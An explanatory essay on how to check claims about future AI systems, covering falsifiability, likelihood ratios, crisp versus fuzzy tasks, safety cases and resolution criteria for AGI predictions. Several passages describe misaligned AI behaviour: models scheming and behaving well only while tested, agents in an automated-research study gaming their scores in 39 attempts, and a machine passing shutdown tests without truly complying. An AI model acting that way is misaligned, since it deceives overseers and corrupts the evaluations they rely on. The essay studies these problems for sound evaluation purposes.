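# How to check claims about future AI systems by objective tests and expert judgement

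## What it means to check a claim before the system exists

An AI proposal is a plan for an AI system or method, together with its authors' claims about what it will do. Proposals appear in research papers, grant applications, company announcements and the safety documents that developers publish around a release. The systems they describe range from products a few months away to machines that nobody yet knows how to build. Somebody has to decide whether to fund the work, regulate it or switch the system on before the best evidence is available, which is how the finished system behaves in use.

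People settle such claims in two broad ways. An objective test is a procedure fixed in advance that gives the same result whoever applies it, such as a program that counts the wrong words in a transcript or a chess match under the usual rules. Expert judgement is an assessment by people who know the field, made without a procedure that fixes the answer, as when a reviewer reads a design and concludes that it will not work. In *AI Evaluation*, a survey of how researchers measure AI systems, Hernández-Orallo (2016) found that researchers very frequently use benchmarks (collections of problems with a scoring rule), and described assessment by human observers as usually informal and subjective.

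A test is objective if its result doesn't depend on who does the grading, but that doesn't make the result correct. A scoring program can give everybody the same answer and still measure the wrong thing. And an experienced reviewer's judgement can be correct even if she could never turn her reasons into a procedure.

A claim is checkable in advance if someone can get evidence that could count against it before anyone builds the system or relies on it. A claim can be true without being checkable in this way, and many false claims are easy to check. Being testable eventually is not enough. For example, a design for human-level intelligence may well get a fair test in thirty years, once the machine is finished, but a funder who has to decide in the first year can't use that result.

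The definition sets two deadlines, the system's completion and its use, which can be far apart. Before the system is built, the assessor has to rely on other evidence, such as earlier systems, smaller versions or the design. Between completion and use, the assessor can examine the system itself, though perhaps not for long.

### Three example claims

Three claims show how much the difficulty varies:

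- A speech recogniser, not yet built, will make under 5% errors on a fixed hidden test set, meaning a set of recordings that its developers have never had access to.
- An architecture with many parts will reach human-level intelligence once it is complete.
- A developer's next model will not covertly pursue goals of its own.

The speech claim is about the number that the test produces, so once the recogniser exists, anyone with the recordings and the agreed transcripts can settle the claim by running the test. The same test would not settle a wider claim, such as that the recogniser will work in a noisy kitchen. Before the recogniser exists, the developers can still write down the test, and a sceptic can look at how similar recognisers have done on similar recordings.

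The architecture claim has no such test. Hernández-Orallo recommends judging specialised systems by their tasks and general systems by their abilities, and he calls measuring abilities the more elusive problem. "Human-level intelligence" is the broadest kind of ability claim, and two competent people could watch the same finished machine and disagree about whether it had reached that level.

Researchers call the behaviour in the last claim scheming. The claim is hard to check because it asserts an absence. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, contrasts ordinary AI research, which shows what a system can do, with safety research, which has to show what a system will not do even under pressure. One good demonstration is enough to establish an ability, but not to establish that a behaviour never occurs. A model that schemes would also have reason to behave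 well during testing.

### Falsifiability, and where it runs out

The best-known standard for claims that might turn out wrong is the philosopher Karl Popper's falsifiability, which counts a theory as scientific if some possible observation would contradict it. Popper (1957) wrote in the essay *Science* that he first worked on the question of when to call a theory scientific in the autumn of 1919, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains his answer in detail. Einstein's theory of relativity implied that light bends towards massive bodies, which Newtonian physics made improbable, and the eclipse measurements of 1919 could have contradicted Einstein's theory. Popper thought that no human behaviour could count against psychoanalysis, because it could explain any behaviour.

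Popper also required people to agree beforehand which observations would refute a theory. Otherwise, its defenders can rescue it after each failure by adding an assumption, as he accused Marxists of doing when their predictions did not come true. This requirement applies directly to AI proposals.

The speech claim meets this standard easily. So does the claim about scheming, since one confirmed case would refute it. The architecture claim has more difficulty because it includes the words "once it is complete". Unless the proposal defines "complete", its proponent can explain away any failure. If the design has twelve parts and a version with five of them disappoints, the proponent can answer that seven are missing. If a version with all twelve disappoints, the proponent can say that a thirteenth is needed.

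Falsifiability is a property of a claim's logic, and an assessor also needs to know what will happen in practice. Popper distinguished the two. A single counter-instance logically refutes a universal statement, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that in practice the observation may be biased or mistaken, so researchers have to decide whether to accept it. AI research already has a dispute of this kind. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on scheming with the ape-language studies of the 1960s and 1970s, and argues that many reports of scheming rely on anecdotes. Its argument does not settle whether future models will scheme, but it shows that a striking transcript does not by itself refute the third claim.

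A claim can be falsifiable in principle even though every feasible test would give almost no information about it. This further gap matters more for decisions. Recognizing such cases requires a measure of how much information a test result gives about the claim.

### How far a passed test should move belief

That measure is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable a result is if the claim is true than if it is false.

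Suppose an assessor gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, and she has a test that a true claim would pass with probability 0.9 and a false claim with probability 0.3. Out of a hundred such claims, we would expect 20 to be true, with 18 of them passing, and 80 to be false, with 24 of them passing. True claims account for 18 of the 42 passes, so if the claim passes, she should raise her estimate to about 43%.

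The likelihood ratio gives the same answer faster. Here it is 0.9 divided by 0.3, which is 3. Odds are the chance that a claim is true set against the chance that it is false, so a belief of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

and 1 to 4 becomes 3 to 4, or about 43%.

Suppose the test were easier, so that a false claim would pass with probability 0.8. The same 18 true claims would pass, but so would 64 of the eighty false ones, and only about 22% of the 82 passing claims would be true. The assessor would learn almost nothing from a pass, even though the claim was falsifiable and had been tested.

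| | Harder test | Easier test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pass if the claim is true | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance of a pass if the claim is false | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 3 | 1.125 |
| Belief after a pass (20% before) | 43% | 22% |
| Belief after a failure (20% before) | 3% | 11% |

People leave out the second row. A developer who reports that a system passed has not said how often a bad system would pass too. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes this point about red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time against both unsafe and safe models, a failed attack is no evidence about whether the model is safe. If it succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and 10% against safe ones, one failed attack multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. Kaur also stresses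 that testers can do this arithmetic before they run anything, if they have estimates of the two rates.

Making a claim more specific can raise its likelihood ratio. *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022) uses an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl. One theory predicts that it will rain in Turin on three days next month. Another predicts rain on the third, the fourth and the seventh. In a month of thirty days, 4,060 patterns of wet and dry days fit the first prediction and only one fits the second. A success for the second theory is far more impressive, because a forecaster who knew nothing about the weather would almost never guess the exact days.

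The philosopher Deborah Mayo holds that data support a claim only if the test would probably have exposed the claim as false if it were false. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, argues that a likelihood ratio can look strong even when the test fails this condition. One of her worries is selective reporting. Suppose that a developer runs ten independent tests of the harder kind above and publishes one that the system passed. Even if the claim were false, the system would pass at least one of the ten about 97% of the time, so the published pass has a ratio of barely more than 1, and belief stays close to 20%. An assessor who uses the single-test ratio of 3 will greatly overstate the evidence.

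Her other worry is about the choice of alternative, since a ratio compares only two hypotheses and there may be others. Seeing one white swan strongly favours "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black", but it is very weak evidence that the figure is 90%. The architecture claim can have the same problem. A good early result may be far more probable if the design leads to human-level intelligence than if the design is useless. But the result may be just as probable if the design does well on early tests and then stalls, which is the possibility a funder should worry about.

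Van Dongen and colleagues disagree with Mayo that the severity of a test should still matter once the data are in. They think it matters earlier, when choosing a test whose result can be expected to shift belief a great deal. For someone assessing an AI proposal, both views lead to largely the same practical advice, which is to choose the test beforehand, make it one that a false claim would probably fail, and report every run.

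The probabilities in the worked example are stipulated, but in real cases somebody has to estimate them, and the estimates can be rough. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, which examined a claim close to the third example. Google DeepMind had published a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. For each body of evidence, the reviewers asked whether it was more likely to appear if the claim was true than if it was false. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show the stealth of a human expert on the tasks DeepMind had designed. They found only weak support for the broader claim that the model lacked such stealth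 where it would matter in deployment.

They declined to publish numbers because the probabilities were too subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main dispute was over whether the tasks measured the right thing. Using the likelihood ratio without publishing numbers seems sensible when there is little data. It is still worth asking how a false claim would have fared, even if the answer is only "probably about as well as a true one".

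### Why there may be no test to run

So far the assessor has had a test to run. Often she has no test, or no useful one, for five common reasons.

The most obvious difficulty is that the system does not exist yet. This will remain true for years for the architecture claim, and until training ends for the claim about the next model. Results from the present model are of limited help. The DeepMind safety case relies on models lacking certain abilities, and Barrett and colleagues point out that developers are actively working to add some of them.

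Even when a system exists, testing it enough to check a claim may be impractical. Kaur calculates how much an assessor should learn when testers try 520 prompts, the size of a public benchmark called AdvBench, and see no harmful output. If the assessor is deciding whether the model misbehaves once in 100 prompts or half as often, this result is nearly fourteen times as probable under the lower rate. If the choice is between once in 1,000 prompts and half as often, the factor drops to about 1.3, which would move an assessor from 50% confidence in the lower rate to about 56%. For behaviour rarer than about 1.4 times in 100,000 prompts, even 100,000 trials without harmful output would not double the odds in favour of the lower rate. The calculation assumes that the trials are roughly independent, and Kaur leaves open how much adaptive testing could improve on it. Still, simple repetition provides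 the least evidence about the rare and catastrophic failures that worry people most.

A test that takes a year is of little use for a release planned for next month. The review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months for a single round, and it expresses doubt that developers under commercial pressure will want to wait that long. A result that comes too late for one release can still be valuable to the team planning the next model.

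Other tests are dangerous. An engineer can load a bridge girder until it breaks, but Navaie observes that nobody can ethically test to failure when the failure might be a catastrophe, and that safety researchers therefore have to work from sparse and indirect evidence. The most informative way to test whether a model would take an opportunity to do serious harm is to give it a real one, which is what the testers are trying to avoid.

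For some claims, nobody agrees what result would settle the question. This is the architecture claim's deepest problem, because more money and time would not solve it. Less ambitious claims have this problem too. Barrett and colleagues found that DeepMind's safety case never defined "severe harm", so before they could begin they had to define it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

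These obstacles call for different remedies, which determine the order of the work. An assessor first separates the parts of a claim that a test can settle from the parts that people must judge. The tasks involved range from crisp ones, with clear criteria that experts agree on, to fuzzy ones, where competent people may disagree. She then words the prediction so that it can be proved wrong, chooses a test, and considers whether it measures what the claim is about. Where no test is available, she turns to experts, evidence from partial and smaller systems, and structured arguments such as safety cases. She usually has to make a decision before all of this is finished, using the evidence she has. Once the system exists and the results are in, she scores the claim by the rules she wrote down at the start.

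## Separating what can be tested from what must be judged

Most AI proposals mix work that a test can settle with claims that no test can settle yet. Suppose a company announces "a memory system that halves the cost of long conversations and brings us closer to human-level AI". Halving the cost is an objectively evaluable assignment, or assignment for short, which is a piece of work with an objective test, stated beforehand, that will settle whether it succeeded. In this case, anyone can compare the bills. The part about human-level AI is an open-ended design claim, which is a claim that a design will lead to some broad ability or property that has no agreed test.

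Keeping the two claims apart prevents two opposite mistakes. An assessor who treats the announcement as a single claim may see the lower bills and credit the company with progress towards human-level AI, although the bills are very weak evidence of that. Or she may decide that the claim about human-level AI is untestable and dismiss a useful memory system along with it.

### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and unreliable judges

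Whether a piece of work can become an assignment depends on how clear its criteria are. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places research tasks on a range from crisp to fuzzy. The distinction comes from a 2024 essay by Jan Leike, who works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. On a crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the correct answer. On a fuzzy task, such as working out what a research paper implies, it is harder to specify what makes an answer good, and reasonable experts may disagree.

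Bowkis and colleagues also count recognising objects in pictures as fuzzy, because people can reliably tell whether a photograph contains a bus without being able to say exactly what makes the answer right. They call such tasks easy to supervise. On other fuzzy tasks, which they call hard to supervise, human judgement is systematically wrong. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, without supporting evidence. They gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

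For an assessor, whether the judges might all share a mistake matters more than whether the criteria are clear. If ten people agree that a photograph shows a bus, she can rely on them. Ten physicists asked about the aether in 1880 would also have agreed, but they shared a mistake that asking more physicists would not have corrected.

*Can we safely automate alignment research* (Carlsmith, 2025) divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" domains, they have a clear metric, such as a model's error in predicting internet text. In normal science, they also ask whether an experiment was well conducted, how to interpret it and what to try next. These questions are fuzzier, but later experiments help to answer them, and Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly strong record of evaluating this kind of work. In conceptual research, such as philosophy and futurism, people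 mostly have to think and argue, and they never get to see the answer. He thinks their record there is pretty weak.

He counts work as conceptual only if no empirical test is available by the time someone has to evaluate it. For example, some ideas about deceptive AI began as theory, but researchers could test them once models became more capable. A claim that only experts could judge two years ago may be testable today, so claims need to be sorted again whenever applicants request more money for a proposal.

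*Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing test tasks, offers a rough check an assessor can use to tell where a task lies on the range. Two experts read the description of the task, and each writes a program to verify solutions. If the description is good enough, any solution that passes one program will pass the other. The guide rejects tasks such as "make this game more fun", where the two programs would have little in common.

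Much work needs both tests and judgement, and graders often score it with a rubric, a list of separate criteria for one task. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a system that labels each criterion as verifiable or fuzzy. If an answer has to contain a particular time or option letter, a program extracts it and compares it with the known target. A judge assesses the criteria that require understanding language. *sudo L7* (2026) uses rubrics for 60 open-ended software engineering tasks, because a single fixed test suite would have required every valid solution to take the same form. The rubrics contain 1,287 criteria in all, with a median of 22 per task, and an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion marked essential.

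With a rubric, people do much of the judging earlier, when they decide what to look for. For the benchmark in *OfficeTown* (2026), 71 experts from eight professional domains reviewed candidate tasks with a total of 32,274 criteria. They made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split criteria, about one for every eight criteria. They were judging the test and did not have any AI system's answers in front of them. Their work makes the grading more consistent and probably better, but if a rubric omits something important, every answer will be graded without it.

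### What the claim says and what supports it

Proposals also differ in the form of their claims and in the support they offer. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, treat every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction and sort predictions into four types:

- Timelines and outcomes give a date for a milestone, such as "an AI will pass the Turing test by 2000".
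- Scenarios say what will follow if certain conditions hold. One example is that human-level AI, if it can be copied easily and run cheaply, will put ordinary people out of work on a large scale.
- Plans say that anyone who carries out a certain course of action will reach a certain goal, for instance that scanning a human brain and simulating the scan will produce an AI.
- Issues and metastatements concern problems with some or all approaches, or the field as a whole. One example is the claim that nobody can build an AI without a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology, the theory of knowledge.

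Most AI proposals are plans. A timeline can be checked once its date passes, but when a plan disappoints, its proponent can say that nobody carried it out properly, just as the architecture's proponent could always say that a part was missing. An assessor should therefore ask what would count as carrying out the plan properly.

The other half of the scheme lists six methods for supporting predictions. A causal model predicts an outcome from facts about how something works. A non-causal model extends a trend without explaining it, as Moore's law does for the number of transistors on a chip. Someone taking the outside view groups a case with others that seem similar and expects it to turn out as they did. The remaining methods are philosophical argument, expert judgement and non-expert judgement. Many predictions combine several of the six methods.

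An assessor who knows what method a proposal uses can choose better questions to ask about it. If it rests on the outside view, which predicts from similar cases, she can ask why those cases belong together. Armstrong and colleagues say forecasters rarely justify this. If it rests on a trend, they suggest imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the pattern would have survived. They apply this test to the economist Robin Hanson's model, which treats farming and industry as steps in a series of revolutions and predicts when the next will come. If Europe had lacked large coal reserves, the industrial revolution might have come much later, so the dates look too accidental to support a forecast. Moore's law holds up better under the test, though it may depend on a free market. Armstrong and colleagues describe the test as new and in need of refinement.

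Separating the methods can also show that the strong evidence supports only the easy part of a claim. Suppose an expert says that human-level AI will arrive when computers reach a certain power, and uses Moore's law to work out the year. The trend in computing power may be very well documented, but it is still the expert's opinion that this much power will be enough, and the whole forecast depends on that opinion.

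Some arguments don't seem to contain a testable claim. Armstrong and colleagues recommend extracting the most reasonable falsifiable version, even if the argument's author would disown it. For example, the philosopher John Lucas argued that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, a statement about itself that a consistent formal system can express but not prove. His argument puts no limit on what a machine could do, so it is unclear how to test it. Armstrong and colleagues extract a weaker but testable prediction that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AIs.

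An extracted claim often rules out less than the original seemed to. Bruce Edmonds showed that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. Armstrong and colleagues point out that this result still allows a program that beats every human in every situation a human would ever meet.

### Five questions for each claim

To sort a proposal, an assessor can first write out each claim separately, splitting any sentence that joins two of them. She then asks five questions about each:

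1. Is an outcome stated? If the world would look the same whether the claim were true or false, she goes back to the proponent and asks for something observable.
2. Would independent graders agree on whether the outcome had occurred? The exercise with two experts and two checking programs is a good way to find out. If they would disagree, she needs expert judgement, perhaps with a rubric.
3. Can anyone observe the outcome before the decision? If not, she records the claim so that somebody can score it later, and looks for evidence that will arrive sooner.
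4. Is the test affordable? The price includes time and danger as well as money. If it is too high, she looks for a smaller or safer version.
5. Could a system pass the test while the claim is false? If that could easily happen, she narrows the claim to what a pass would establish and lists the remainder as a separate claim.

A claim that passes all five questions is an assignment. The answer to the last question is rarely a flat "no", because almost any test can be passed by luck or by a route nobody thought of. In terms of the likelihood ratio, the question is how probable a pass would be if the claim were false, and an assessor has to decide what probability she can tolerate.

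All five questions are worth asking even after a claim has failed one, because it may have several faults. If a claim's outcome is vague and its test is ten years away, agreeing on a clearer outcome fixes only the first fault.

### One proposal, six claims

In an invented example, a laboratory proposes to build a machine with twelve modules and wants ten years of funding. The funder has agreed to pay for a one-year pilot before deciding on the rest. By the end of that year, the laboratory expects to have a finished memory module and a small prototype of the whole machine. The proposal contains six claims.

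| Claim | Where it fails | What the funder does with it |
|---|---|---|
| The design follows the principles of human thought | No outcome stated | Returns it to the laboratory |
| The memory module will correctly answer 90% of a hidden set of factual questions about 1,000 documents it has read once | Nowhere | Sets it as an assignment |
| The planning module will write research plans as good as a competent scientist's | Graders would disagree | Sends it to experts, after removing the parts that a program can check |
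| Scores on a named benchmark will keep rising until the machine is 1,000 times the prototype's size | Too expensive | Tests smaller increases |
| The machine will always let its operators switch it off | A system could pass while the claim is false | Tests a narrow version and asks for an argument for the rest |
| With all twelve modules in place, the machine will reach human-level intelligence | Graders would disagree, and the machine will be nine years late for the decision | Keeps it as an open-ended design claim |

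The memory claim can be tested because it is narrow. The questions have short factual answers, so a program can mark them, and the funder can use documents written after the proposal so that the module can't have learnt the answers earlier. The test takes days. A module that passed might still not help with reasoning, which the claim doesn't cover.

The funder may be able to make the claim about human thought testable. She can ask the laboratory what this machine would do that a machine built on other principles would not. If the laboratory answers that it will learn an unfamiliar board game from ten examples, she can apply the five questions to that new claim. If the laboratory has no answer, she should treat the original claim as a description of the design and give it no weight as evidence.

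A program can check whether a research plan stays within its budget and whether the papers it cites exist. Experts must judge whether the research is worth doing, and their judgement on this may be unreliable. Bowkis and colleagues include deciding which research directions to pursue in their list of hard-to-supervise tasks.

Everybody would accept a benchmark result as a test of the claim about size, but nobody will pay for a machine a thousand times larger than the prototype during a pilot. Versions three, ten and thirty times its size might be affordable. If the scores level off at ten, that is strong evidence against the claim. If they keep rising to thirty, most of the range up to a thousand is still untested.

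The laboratory can test part of the switch-off claim by sending the prototype 10,000 stop commands in a simulator and counting how often it obeys. The funder can accept "the prototype obeys stop commands in this simulator" as an assignment. But a machine would also get a perfect score if it obeyed only because it was too weak to resist, or if it obeyed in the simulator but behaved differently outside it. The claim that the machine will "always" obey therefore needs an argument about why the result should carry over to the finished machine.

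The remaining claim, about human-level intelligence, is the reason for the project. In the 2014 scheme it is a plan supported mainly by expert judgement. The funder and the laboratory could agree today on a set of examinations that would count as human-level performance, which would resolve disagreement between graders. But the funder would still have to decide nine years before the machine could take the examinations.

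### Ten alignment failures turned into assignments

Most alignment research has seemed to need expert judgement. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, calls automating it a hard fuzzy task, and reports little progress on such tasks despite considerable effort in 2025. But he thinks researchers can avoid much of the difficulty by making progress measurable in one area after another. Where no measure exists, he suggests writing a rubric, optimising against it and refining it until it is hard to cheat. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that AI agents had outperformed human researchers on one problem of this kind: training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

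A larger attempt followed in August. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could invent training methods that reduce ten known faults in language models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards). Two of the three authors list Anthropic as an affiliation, and the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Five agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a method, spent about 30 minutes training a small open model with it, and received a score.

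The score measures how much of the available improvement a method achieves. On each benchmark it is

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

where 1 is a perfect score. A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the researchers combined the shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies the numbers together and takes the root. An ordinary average would give 45% to a method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and nothing on another. The geometric mean gives it zero, so an agent has to improve on every benchmark at once. The researchers also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

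To catch methods that might pass without fixing the fault, the researchers kept one benchmark for each fault hidden from the agents. They also tested selected methods on models up to 4.7 times larger and with Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents awkward situations for another over several turns of conversation. On all ten faults, the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The selected methods also did better in almost all of the Petri audits, and the gains carried over to the larger models. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, which is good evidence that a single score would have been a poor test.

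For comparison, 28 human researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. They had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen and colleagues then implemented and scored by the same procedure. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the humans closed 20%.

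These figures favour the agents, because the human researchers had one attempt and never saw a score, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and decline to call it a direct comparison. A fairer test would let the humans see their results and revise. The study does show that agents can search a large number of methods cheaply once somebody has supplied a way to score them. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. In a separate experiment, starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference to how well they did.

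Some of the scoring is also not strictly objective. Some benchmarks compare answers by a fixed rule, but others use a language model as the judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both conducted and graded the main Petri audits. Another judge might have graded some of the conversations differently. The check for damage to other abilities was also too coarse to reliably detect a drop of up to 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for following instructions dropped with all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points with five of them. It would be safer to say that the methods avoided a collapse in these abilities than that they preserved them.

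Scoring the research also gave the agents an opportunity to cheat. The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. None of the 39 became a reported method.

Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and that even their benchmarks are only stand-ins for how a model behaves in use. People had already done much of the work that required judgement before the agents started. They had picked ten faults, found benchmarks for them, and read about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each benchmark to check that it measured the right behaviour. A fault that nobody has noticed has no benchmark, so the agents would have nothing to optimise.

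### What splitting leaves out

That warning leads to an objection to the whole procedure. People who worry about alignment worry most about failures that nobody can measure, and a method that sets measurable assignments may spend its effort on failures that can be measured. A reader made a similar complaint in a comment on Leike's essay, saying that one of his measures could be computed but did not reflect the hard thing researchers were trying to study. The funder has the same problem with the twelve modules, because every module could pass its test and the finished machine could still be nowhere near human-level intelligence.

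Suppose the funder thinks there is a 50% chance that all twelve modules can be made to work, and a 10% chance that, if they do, together they will produce human-level intelligence. She then gives the plan a 5% chance of success (0.5 × 0.1). If years of successful assignments show her that every module works, her estimate rises only to 10%, and she still thinks the plan will probably fail. Failure is more informative here, because learning that one indispensable module can't work would reduce her estimate for this design to zero.

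The 10% applies to a claim the proposal never states, that twelve working modules are enough. The funder should add it to the list as a seventh claim. Otherwise it is easy to treat the successful tests as if they had settled it.

Some tasks that look crisp also depend on judgement. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of red-teaming done by an AI system instead of human testers. Even if the successes are simply counted, someone has to choose which behaviours to look for, build the test environment and interpret what happened. Leike, answering a commenter who raised this problem, agreed that research is full of such choices but thought that most of them arguably don't matter much. An assessor can check whether they matter in a particular case by asking a second team to make the choices afresh. If the result changes, she should treat the task as fuzzy.

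Bowkis and colleagues sensibly say that splitting helps when people can judge each part more reliably than the whole. They leave open how often alignment research meets this condition, and they add that even correct findings can combine into an overconfident conclusion if they share an assumption. The funder's case meets the condition for some claims but not others. She can judge a memory test far better than a design for general intelligence, but splitting "human-level intelligence" into twelve vaguer abilities would not help, because each would be open to dispute.

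Where the condition holds, splitting a claim leaves less to disagree about. Armstrong and colleagues observe that competing experts often make broad arguments that don't address each other, and that exposing hidden assumptions lets people decide the issue on narrower grounds. After the pilot, the funder and the laboratory no longer need to argue about whether the memory module works, and can spend the meeting discussing why anyone should expect twelve such modules to form a mind.

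## Wording a prediction about general AI so that it can fail

Most people who make claims like the laboratory's speak of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, rather than human-level intelligence. They usually mean a machine that can do most of the intellectual work people can do, but they set very different thresholds. In 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he was 70 to 80% of the way to AGI, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had already arrived. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, Huang had in mind an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. The two men could therefore disagree about whether AGI exists even if they agreed about everything today's systems can do.

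The investor Nathan Benaich publishes an annual *State of AI Report* with predictions for the next twelve months, and he grades them a year later. He marked two of his ten previous predictions as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, under a rule that a prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them. The last of his nine predictions in October 2026 was "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?") that it is the only one of the nine without a definition, so nobody knows what the rule would apply to.

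### The parts of a checkable prediction

The remedy is to write resolution criteria, which are rules that say what will count as the prediction having come true or failed. Good criteria settle eight things before anyone sees a result:

- **System:** which systems count, and whether a single one has to do everything.
- **Task:** what the system has to do, and on what material.
- **Harness and budget:** the software around the model during the test, such as its tools, memory and prompts, and how much time, money and human help it may use.
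- **Threshold:** the score it needs, and how many attempts it gets.
- **Date:** when the prediction expires.
- **Decider:** who rules on the result.
- **Fallback:** what happens if the test disappears, changes or leaks.
- **Refuting result:** what would count against the claim.

A prediction needs a stated refuting result as well as a threshold for success, because often nobody runs the test or the developer never finishes the system. Unless the criteria cover these cases, the two sides will disagree about whether the prediction was wrong or untested.

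A prediction can cover much of this in a sentence. In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja gives a 90% probability that, by the end of March 2027, AI agents will be able to succeed at least 50% of the time on software engineering tasks that take people at least eight hours. The evidence is to come from the research organisation METR or from "other publicly available evaluations", which provide a fallback if METR stops publishing.

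### Rewriting a claim about general intelligence

Suppose the laboratory with the twelve-module machine tells its funder, "This approach will lead to general intelligence." She can turn this into a prediction by adding one part at a time. Each addition makes the claim easier to check but also has a drawback.

| Part | Words added | What she gains | What she gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | The laboratory's twelve-module machine, with no changes once testing is arranged, | The laboratory can't take credit for somebody else's machine | Other machines built on the same approach |
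| Task | will attempt 100 office jobs, ten from each of ten occupations, which outside professionals write after the machine is final | An observable outcome, on jobs the machine can't have practised | Physical work, and projects that last for months |
| Harness and budget | with a web browser, ordinary office software, $50 of computing per job and no human help, | Nobody can rescue a weak machine with special tools or huge spending | What the machine could do with better tools |
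| Threshold | and in one attempt at each will match a working professional on at least 80 jobs, including six from every occupation, | Skill in one occupation can't hide failure in another | The difference between a near miss and a complete failure |
| Date | by the end of the tenth year. | The laboratory can't say "eventually" | A success in the eleventh year |
| Decider | Three members of each occupation will compare the work without knowing who or what produced it. | The laboratory doesn't grade itself | Some consistency, since another three might disagree |
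| Fallback | If the jobs leak, the professionals will write new ones. If they can't, the prediction is void. | A leak can't decide the result | The certainty of getting an answer |
| Refuting result | A lower score, or an unfinished machine, counts as failure. | The laboratory can't blame a missing module | The ability to tell a bad idea from bad management |

The second row changes the claim far more than the other rows do. It makes the prediction about 100 office jobs, so the idea that success at those jobs would show general intelligence becomes another claim on the funder's list.

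A machine whose true success rate on such jobs is 80% would, by chance, do fewer than 80 out of 100 about 44% of the time, and the rule about occupations makes failure even more likely. If its true rate is 90% in every occupation and its successes are independent, it will satisfy both rules about 98% of the time. So the laboratory should accept a threshold of 80 only if it expects the machine's true rate to be noticeably higher than 80%.

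The finished prediction is fair, but its result will come too late for the funder's decision, so she also needs a prediction that can fail during the pilot. The laboratory believes the modules will achieve together what they can't achieve separately, so it can predict that the pilot's prototype will do more of the jobs than a version with the connections between modules switched off. If the two versions do equally well, the laboratory will have less reason to expect twelve modules to form a mind.

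### Asking for the result that would refute the idea

A recent benchmark, *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), treats this step as a separate skill. It gave four language models groups of related research papers and asked each model for one small next experiment. Every proposal had to fill in six fields: the gap in the literature, a hypothesis, the smallest test that could decide it, one decisive measurement, the result that would support the hypothesis and the result that would refute it.

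Some papers examined how language models answer questions about long documents. One reported that a model invents fewer facts if it first retrieves relevant passages and then reasons about them, while another held that retrieving more text was enough. The better of two proposed tests gave both methods the same amount of retrieved text, counted unsupported claims as that amount grew, and stated in advance which result would reject the hypothesis. The weaker proposal did not say which result would do so, and it exceeded the budget.

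Another AI model compared 1,200 pairs of proposals, judging each pair twice with the order reversed. Wang and colleagues excluded 250 pairs from the ranking because the verdict depended on the order or at least one judgement was a tie. Among the proposals as the models wrote them, the refuting result almost never decided the winner. It was the only deciding factor in one of 180 judgements examined more closely. All the models could state a refuting result when told to, but they differed more in whether the test was small and feasible and whether the measurement isolated the proposed cause. One losing proposal used a combined score that would have improved under many different explanations.

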